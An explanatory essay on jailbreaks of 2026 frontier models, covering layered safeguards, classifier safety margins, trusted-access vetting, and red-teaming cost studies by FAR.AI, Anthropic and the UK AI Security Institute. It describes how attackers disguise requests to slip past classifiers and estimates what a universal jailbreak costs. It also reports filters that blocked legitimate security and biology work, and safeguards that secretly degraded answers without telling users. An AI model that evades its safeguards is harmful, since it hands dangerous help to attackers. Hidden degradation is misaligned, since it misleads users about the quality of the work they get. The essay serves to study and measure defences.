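# Jailbreaks after frontier model launches: how they spread, how developers respond, and whether to govern outputs or capability

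## What a jailbreak gets around

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains an output the developer meant to block. Safeguards are the measures that prevent misuse, including training the model to refuse, separate filters, access rules and monitoring. Jailbreaks tend to circulate within days of a major model's release and often involve requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

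In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a leading model. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It restored access on 1 July.

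### Abilities first, restrictions afterwards

Large language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text and code, which gives them abilities that can be used for good or harm. For example, much the same knowledge of how programs fail lets a model help repair them or help break into them. Developers therefore add refusal training, which uses feedback from human or AI raters on the model's answers to steer it towards declining harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, describes this training as the first line of defence, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

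Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to requests, and the model keeps its underlying abilities. There is fairly direct evidence for this. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusals from open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). If refusal training had erased the knowledge, removing the refusals would not bring it back. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, relies on the same fact when it tests what its model can do in biology. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from "helpful-only" versions, built to answer where the released model would refuse, and from tests with the filters switched off.

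The filters are even more detached, since they sit outside the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the model launched. The system handed the question to a weaker model. By the time the article came out, Fable 5 answered normally. Presumably the model could have answered all along, and Anthropic had adjusted the filter.

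### The layers, in the order a request meets them

Before a user writes any prompt, developers decide who may use a model and on what terms, and they give the most permissive versions only to people they have vetted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two such schemes, one for defensive security work and one for the life sciences. OpenAI also gives accounts it assesses as higher risk a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, as described in *Path to Astra* (2026). A jailbreak does nothing at this layer, because no prompt can turn an ordinary account into a vetted one. An attacker would have to commit ordinary fraud, using a stolen login or a false identity.

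The next safeguard is the input classifier. A classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that staff write a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what to allow, and a model generates training examples from them. For instance, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical-weapons agents. When a classifier flags a request or answer on Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable Claude model (Opus 4.8 at launch). That model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

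To get past this layer, a jailbreak has to make a request look harmless to a separate system from the one that will answer it. Anthropic acknowledges that this happens. But the company also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin, so some successful jailbreaks obtain only harmless answers.

The request then reaches the model, which may refuse on its own. This is the layer that people usually have in mind when they talk about jailbreaking, and a clever prompt can defeat it outright. Developers have made it harder to defeat. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. (The gap probably overstates the progress, since OpenAI generates many of its test prompts by instructing attacker models to break earlier GPT models.)

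Getting past a model's refusals does not turn off the classifiers. SecurityWeek reported that after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what looked like forbidden answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its classifiers are separate from the model and keep running when the refusals are overcome. It added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point about the classifiers' design does not depend on who is right about the screenshots.

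An output classifier reads the answer as well. Anthropic first ran separate classifiers on requests and answers, then found that an answer can look harmless alone but harmful beside the question that prompted it. It replaced them with an "exchange" classifier that reads both together. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power. To reduce the computation, Anthropic added a lightweight probe that checks the main model's internal activity on every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The full system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real use. To beat it, a jailbreak has to disguise the request, the answer and the connection between them, and keep the model's internal activity from looking suspicious.

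The last safeguard is log review, which happens after the model has answered. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual conversations, then searches the summaries for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Staff can warn an account holder or close the account. A jailbreak doesn't erase the logs, so an attacker who needed two hundred tries leaves a record of them all. But log review can't take back an answer, and it works only if the developer hosts the model, so it doesn't cover open-weight models running on other people's machines.

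The stack protects better when its layers fail on different requests. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a classifier also catches 900 of the 1,000. If the two fail independently, about 10 get through. If the classifier catches the same 900 that the model refuses, 100 get through and the classifier adds nothing. The title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) states a finding close to this second case. In Anthropic's tests of its first constitutional classifiers, however, the classifiers stopped many attempts that the model alone did not. 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model with refusal training alone, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers on. Anthropic was testing its own product on attacks it chose, but the results do suggest that the overlap depends on how the developer builds the filter, and that the number of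 layers is a poor measure of a defence.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks, uplift and dual use

Jailbreaks differ enormously in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. If a recipe assistant's maker had told it never to discuss desserts, a narrow jailbreak might produce a custard recipe but fail on everything from meringue to ice cream. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most of the forbidden requests in a domain, so it would produce recipes for most desserts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests safeguards, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The difference matters because serious harm usually takes many steps, and a narrow jailbreak helps an attacker with perhaps one of them.

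Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other tools and public sources already offer. The custard recipe provides no uplift if it is already printed on the packet. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021 would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift, assuming nothing else could find it then. Finding it today would provide none, because every scanner already detects it. The output is the same in both cases, so nobody can judge uplift from a screenshot.

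A dual-use request is useful to both defenders and attackers, so the request alone does not show intent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Its developers began by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked every question about how venom harms people would have blocked that research too.

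Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are the sensitive domains because dual use and uplift are both high, and because one person's misuse can harm many people. The UK AI Security Institute found that models outperformed PhD-level biologists by up to 60% on its open-ended questions. In one of its studies, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a virology procedure as those using only the internet, though being able to write a protocol doesn't mean being able to carry it out in a laboratory. Models' abilities are more advanced in cybersecurity. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra try to attack a widely used web browser, supervised by experts who weren't allowed to offer ideas. The model produced a working attack after 29 hours, but on a build that turned out to lack some protections. It took 12 more hours to produce one for the official release.

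Security work also shows why filters struggle. Professional testers routinely break into systems at the owner's request. They differ from criminals in who they are and what authorisation they hold, and a classifier cannot check either from a prompt.

### Output control and capability control

Everything from the input classifier to the output classifier is output control, which limits what a deployed model will say or do but leaves its underlying abilities intact. Capability control limits what a model is able to do or who has access to that ability.

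Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. Quartz (2026) described the two as differing primarily in their "output controls". Anthropic has written that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities", but this is true only of the model with its filters in place. The underlying model has those capabilities, and a good enough universal jailbreak would in effect give a Fable 5 customer access to Mythos 5.

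Restricting the unfiltered edition to vetted users controls capability by limiting access. Developers can also limit what the model learns, since a jailbreak cannot extract an ability the model never acquired. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of a later model, Claude Opus 5.

### What repeated jailbreaks might prove

People draw opposite conclusions from the same jailbreaks. Some conclude that output control has failed. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and these yielded forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. People who hold this view argue that filters hide a dangerous ability without removing it, and that somebody always finds it. Anthropic concedes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks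 is probably impossible.

The other position is that the filters are meant to make misuse slow, costly and visible, and that nobody sensible expected them to be perfect. The best evidence for this position comes from the same institute. In two tests on leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than 7 hours to break the later one. FAR.AI applies the same principle when it measures robustness by how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. During that search, the attacker may give up, get caught or move to a weaker model. The delay is also useful in itself if defenders use it. The institute calls the time between defenders learning of an ability and attackers being able to use it cheaply an "adaptation buffer".

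Part of the disagreement is over what "jailbreak" means. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, developers typically reserve the word for a complete and reliable bypass, while many security researchers apply it to any output the model should have withheld. A count of jailbreaks under the looser definition is a poor measure of danger.

The remaining questions are factual. One is how much of a model's ability survives a jailbreak. Anthropic found that some methods cut a model's score on a hard science test from 74% to as low as 32%, while the institute found near-full accuracy, so the loss evidently varies a lot by method. Another is how long jailbreaking a model stays difficult. The 10-minute jailbreak used a technique that was already public, whereas the 7-hour one required the expert to invent something new. Most of the effort falls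 on whoever finds the jailbreak first. Once the technique is posted, everyone else can use it with almost no effort, so the case for delay holds only if the developer can close the gap before many people use it.

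## Deciding before launch what to block, and for whom

Before launch, a developer has to decide which requests to block and whether to apply the same blocks to every customer. Anthropic avoided most of these decisions with its first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, by not selling it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws by April, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could first.

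A release like this needs few filters, but it is wasteful. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but people who wanted it for translation or accounting couldn't use it. Anthropic said it hoped to sell such models widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the new safeguards first on a weaker Opus model, where a mistake would do less damage.

### One model, two products

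By 9 June, Anthropic had judged the safeguards good enough to release Fable 5 generally with all the filters on. It gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity filters lifted. In its launch post, Anthropic said it also planned a version for biomedical researchers, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on. Because the filters can be turned off separately, a vetted gene-therapy lab doesn't also get help with hacking.

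Anthropic knew that the filters were too broad, and later wrote that improving them first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Releasing it without waiting seems reasonable for most customers, whose work never triggers a filter. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to wait, and the burden of the earlier release fell mostly on biologists and security staff.

Some security professionals doubted that the filters would stop serious attackers. Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks told SC Media that they were "speed bumps rather than barricades". Anthropic has still kept the design of one model with two sets of safeguards, which it describes again in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

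### Four classes of cyber request

In early July Anthropic published the rules behind Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which sort requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
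| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow (any block is a mistake) |

Anthropic classes a request as prohibited rather than high-risk if it would help attackers far more than defenders. It admits that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection, but it blocks these techniques because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

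Security professionals make high-risk requests as part of their daily work. Anthropic decided to block these requests for everyone on Fable 5 because a classifier can't check a tester's identity or authorisation.

Low-risk requests tend to help defence more than attack. The hardest case is finding vulnerabilities, which Anthropic split between the two dual-use classes. If many widely available models can find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it mostly hurts the people who would fix it. But an attacker would gain something new from a flaw that only Fable 5 can find. Anthropic therefore tried to block only "high-uplift vulnerability finding", its term for finding flaws that other models can't.

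I'd expect this boundary to be the most awkward one to enforce.

The rule depends on what rival models can do, so a flaw can move from the high-risk class to the low-risk class when another company releases a better model. The classifier also has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. A request to check code for bugs looks the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a few experts would notice.

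In September Anthropic relaxed this boundary to let any customer use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities. The system still redirects requests for exploits, penetration testing and scans of compiled programs. Anthropic presumably made the exception for compiled programs because outsiders can usually get them, while often only the owner has the source code.

Benign requests offer little or no chance of abuse. Even with these requests, Anthropic's classifiers don't always match the intentions set out in its list. The July list counted taking malware apart as benign, but by October Anthropic was warning ordinary users that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis.

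### A broader block on biology and chemistry

In its earlier models, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests and most chemistry requests because it had become more worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

One test involved adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic asked models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. (Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict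 here, so the test is some distance from designing a whole virus.)

A request's apparent purpose doesn't show whether it is safe, since a weapons programme could describe its work as vaccine research. Anthropic thought failing to block a dangerous request could be catastrophic, so it started with a very broad block and planned to narrow it.

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August. Staff consulted internal and outside experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to allow harmless uses, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests triggered the filter about 85% less often. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly get through. But Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that virology and toxicology stayed off limits, and that Anthropic acknowledged professional biologists and drug developers still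 couldn't use Fable 5 for their research.

### The safety margin and the fallback

Anthropic can adjust how cautious a classifier is. In an invented example, a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how harmful it looks. A plain request for an exploit scores 80, and a clever disguise lowers that to 50. If the developer blocks everything above 60, the disguised request gets through. Lowering the threshold to 30 would block it, along with many harmless requests that score between 30 and 60. This range is the safety margin, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Most of the low-risk dual-use class falls inside it.

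The fallback to Opus 4.8, which came with a notice to the user, made a wide margin more tolerable. With a false positive, the user lost only the difference in quality between two good models, which is much less than they would have lost with a refusal. Attackers gained little from the fallback, since anyone could already use Opus 4.8.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags and counts whole sessions, which can contain many requests, so it isn't the false-positive rate, though people have sometimes taken it for that. For instance, if every session had 50 requests and each had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a filter, about 4.9% of sessions would trigger one. The average also hides large differences between users. Someone who handles security incidents might see the fallback all day, even if someone drafting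 contracts never does.

Benchmarks give some idea of how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. They are the same model, so the filters probably account for most of the gap. The reduction is smaller in some other areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks.

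Fable 5 also had hidden safeguards against helping people develop rival frontier models. After researchers objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". A notice helps honest users understand why an answer got worse, but it also helps attackers learn which wording set off the filter. Still, if a developer secretly degrades answers, every user who gets a disappointing one has reason to wonder whether it was deliberate.

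### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The classifier would flag 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

The classifier catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests, but it also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, or about 100,000. There are about 1,010 false flags for every true one, so a flagged request has roughly a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

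If the developer cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% and the classifier still catches 99% of harmful requests, the number of false flags drops to about 10,000. This is much better for users and for reviewers, whose work falls from about 1,670 hours to about 170 at one minute per flag. But a flagged request still has only about a 1% chance of being harmful, and the classifier still misses one harmful request.

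A single flag is therefore very weak evidence against a user. It can justify sending a question to a weaker model, but not closing the user's account.

The 99% figure is an average over the harmful requests that happen to arrive, most of which might be clumsy. Someone with a working jailbreak can still get through nearly every time. The developer could widen the safety margin to make such a jailbreak harder to find, but false positives would rise again.

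### Complaints from the people who were blocked

False positives fall mainly on people whose ordinary work resembles an attack. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, was among the researchers who publicly reported blocks on harmless tasks. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said legitimate security prompts triggered the fallback significantly more often than Anthropic's 5% figure suggested. Terms as basic as "CVEs", the standard catalogue entries for known software flaws, frequently set it off. Anthropic's figure is an average over all users, so it can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how often a security team will trigger the fallback.

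The complaints also affected Anthropic's business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a backlash over the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions. Anthropic had promoted the model's value for drug discovery while keeping most of that value from the public version. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results from a mix of Mythos and Opus models and acknowledged that the company still blocked life science research tasks in its most capable model.

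Anthropic consistently replied that it had expected the frustration, had been cautious on purpose so it could launch sooner, and would narrow the filters over time. It largely narrowed them, though the classifier it added in late June made false positives more common in routine coding for a while.

Anthropic said that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Some of that drop came from allowing vulnerability finding, not from the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. In the system card, Anthropic also said that it had kept a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable, and that the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

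### Vetting the user

When a prompt can't show who is asking, the developer can check separately, an arrangement called trusted access. Anthropic already had a basic version before Fable 5. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that its researcher ran into a block, applied at noon and was approved by 3:27 that afternoon. The approval lifted the high-risk dual-use blocks but left ransomware and tools for mass data theft off limits. Fast approval helps honest applicants but leaves little time to check anyone carefully.

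In October Anthropic replaced the single level of access with three, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. It is open only to organisations, for up to 75 users each. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
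- Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target time.

An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, because the classifier lacks this information. Applicants must also attest to their security practices, including background checks and frequent replacement of access keys, because attackers have reason to steal a vetted account. Some requests stay blocked at every access level, including those involving extortion or attacks meant to cause physical damage.

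Vetting also gives developers considerable power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. An independent researcher who writes exploits for a living can't get Red Team Access as an individual. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said that the company is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and that it considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over access. These concerns are sensible, but a legitimate defender may be unable to address them.

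Biologists had to wait longer for access. In June Anthropic said some biomedical researchers could join an access programme in the coming weeks. By September it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, but had not yet opened the programme to scientists more broadly.

### How OpenAI divides access

OpenAI faced a similar decision with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with no human directing it step by step.

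OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public anyway, with limits similar to Anthropic's. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, users could ask for defensive work such as secure code review, but not for exploits. OpenAI first gave the full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to extend access for defensive work later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

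The companies differ more in how they treat ordinary accounts. Anthropic's fallback depends mainly on the request, so a hospital's security team and a criminal who type the same words into Fable 5 get the same treatment. OpenAI refuses more requests from accounts it has flagged as high risk. This can spare most people the strictest rules, but OpenAI then has to flag the right accounts. The base-rate problem applies to accounts too, so if attackers are rare, most flagged users may be innocent. A careful attacker with a new account might also start under the looser rules.

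Developers can also move the boundary between releases. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, its November models, as Critical for cybersecurity and High, one level lower, for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's disclosure that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. The new boundaries are probably stricter, in which case OpenAI compensated for a weaker defence by refusing more requests, much as Anthropic does with its safety margin.

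## Testing how hard the safeguards are to break

OpenAI noticed the weaker jailbreak resistance of its GPT-6.2 models through testing. Most such testing is red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards to find their weaknesses. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a forbidden answer, is close to useless as a score for red-teaming unless it is reported with the money or hours spent on the attempts.

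### Why a success rate needs a price

Suppose each attempt on a model has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that the model resists n attempts in a row is 0.99 to the power n, which is about 90% for ten attempts, 37% for a hundred and 0.004% for a thousand. If an attempt costs a cent, anyone with ten dollars can make a thousand attempts and will almost certainly succeed. If each attempt takes a day of expert work, or the developer closes the account after the third attempt, a 1% success rate may be tolerable.

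In one of OpenAI's tests, automated attackers talk to a model over several turns and change strategy in response to its answers. If the attackers get n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. GPT-6 Astra did better on this test than earlier models. The attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training, so Astra probably hadn't just learned to recognise the ones it trained against. But OpenAI ran the test with the classifiers off, so it measures the model's own refusals and not the safety of the product that customers use.

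### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's tests of its constitutional classifiers show why the hours spent trying to break a safeguard should be reported with the rate of harmless requests it refuses. A filter that blocked everything would also survive such tests. Before publishing the first version in early 2025, Anthropic ran a bounty on a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

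Anthropic then built a more practical version, which let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more harmless traffic than the unguarded model and needed about 24% more computing power. In February 2025 Anthropic put a demonstration online with eight levels of chemical-weapons questions and invited the public to get through them. The 339 participants together spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

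Two tests of similar length had different results. The more permissive filters probably explain some of the difference, and a new group of attackers may also explain some.

Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours testing the 2026 successor, which is built around the exchange classifier, and made 198,000 attempts to break it. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. One vulnerability in 1,700 hours is a more informative measure than the success rate of about 0.0005%, since most of the attempts were presumably small variations on ones that had already failed. The successor also refuses very few harmless queries, which makes this result more impressive than the prototype's clean record.

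### What it costs to break four models

Anthropic's figures cover only its own models, attacked by people it recruited or invited. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four companies' models and priced the results. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) began with 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that outside experts reviewed, and the rest are cruder requests with plainly harmful intent.

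FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities, and combined them in 1,500 ways. A program chose 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. Running every combination on every goal and model would have taken more than two million tests, so FAR.AI screened them first. An attack had to work on half of 8 goals in a domain, then on half of 24 different ones, before FAR.AI tested it on the full 72. It counted as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72, or 54 goals.

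| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found | Estimated cost to one attacker, depending on domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 (none found in biology) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 (none found in biology) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
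| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 figures are FAR.AI's total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks its random search found. In the cyber domain alone, Grok 4.5's average was $24. These averages are a little misleading as prices, because an attacker who wants just one jailbreak can't count on finding it for the average amount. FAR.AI must have spent around $3,700 on Grok 4.5 to find 63.

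Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a single attacker would pay to find one universal jailbreak and confirm that it works. The calculation is easiest to follow with invented numbers:

1. An attempt costs 5 cents. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if it fails on more than half.
2. One candidate in ten survives, and confirming a survivor takes another 95 attempts. The average candidate therefore uses 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts.
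3. One candidate in 40 turns out to be universal, so the attacker should expect to make 40 × 17.5 = 700 attempts, which cost $35.
4. If the working candidates are mostly variations on one idea, the attacker has fewer separate chances of finding one. The formula raises the price to allow for this. With a redundancy factor of 2, it becomes $70.

This method puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $206, not $24. The ranking of the models stayed the same at every setting FAR.AI tried, but the dollar amounts varied widely. An attacker who skipped the cheap screening in the first step would pay about $6,200 for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead of $581.

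FAR.AI calculated the $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differently because it found no universal jailbreak of either model, and so had no success rate to put into the formula. It used a standard statistical bound instead. When a long series of trials produces no successes, one can be 95% confident that the expected number of successes was no more than about three. Putting three into the formula gives $14,200. If FAR.AI had run twice as many attacks and all of them had failed, the figure would have roughly doubled without any change in the models. The figure is a lower limit for someone who searches the way FAR.AI did. The true price might be ten times higher, or much lower for someone who searches more cleverly.

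Expertise made a difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer chose, though both sets used the same building blocks. Someone could therefore make Grok 4.5 look more or less safe by quoting only one of these rates.

### Where the FAR.AI numbers are soft

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain FAR.AI tested. The full report contradicts this, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

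Filters outside the model probably account for some of that. When FAR.AI sent the biology goals without any jailbreak, Gemini's interface rejected at least 97% of them before the model wrote anything, and Grok's rejected at least 80%. In cyber, where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks of both, neither interface rejected a single request at that stage. Fable 5's rejected all of them in all five domains. (GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit the pattern so neatly. It blocked almost no chemistry requests this early and still held, so its other layers must have done the work.)

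The grading may account for the rest. FAR.AI used automated graders and checked them against 600 human judgments. The graders wrongly marked 2.3% of safe answers as harmful, but they missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. They evidently aren't spread quite evenly, because FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks of the older Grok 4.3. Still, the result "none found in biology" is less reliable for Grok and Gemini than the other results. Grading errors are less of a concern for the two clean models, because human reviewers checked 200 responses from their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no missed jailbreaks.

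FAR.AI lists other limits. The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The test left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses, which are often the most powerful kind. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and usable, but not whether it was correct, so the test doesn't measure uplift.

The ranking also doesn't penalize a model for blocking harmless requests, because all 360 goals are harmful. That matters a lot for Fable 5, which Anthropic had given an unusually wide safety margin. Part of its clean score came from the same broad blocking that kept some biologists from using it.

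### A floor for everyone

FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets Version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered combination of these public techniques reliably gets dangerous help from it in the five domains. FAR.AI says any frontier developer could meet the standard with defences that other developers have publicly described and already use.

The standard is more useful for failing models than for passing them, because a failure means that the developer has left out protection that its competitors have, while a pass means only that the model withstands common attacks. FAR.AI is clear that passing doesn't certify a model as secure. A minimum standard still has some value, because attackers can switch models. Someone whom Fable 5 turns away can try Grok 4.5, and at these prices the strongest safeguards on the market don't prevent misuse of the models with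 the weakest. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of buying AI systems, which seems like a modest requirement.

### Hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak, and its best-known result is the rise from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red-teaming, Davies (2025) reported times that varied widely with the type of request and the model. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. The team made much faster progress on open-weight models, where an attacker can alter the model itself.

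After a launch, a developer often publishes impressive robustness figures for bioweapons questions, and the same afternoon somebody posts a screenshot of the model producing vile content on another subject. Both can be accurate, because the safeguards are harder to break for biology than for other subjects.

Davies credited the large gains in resistance to jailbreaks to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training. Many people expected jailbreaks to fade as models became clever enough to see through them, but Davies argued that this hasn't been the main cause of progress. In a competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks somewhat better, but capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, according to the published summary of the talk).

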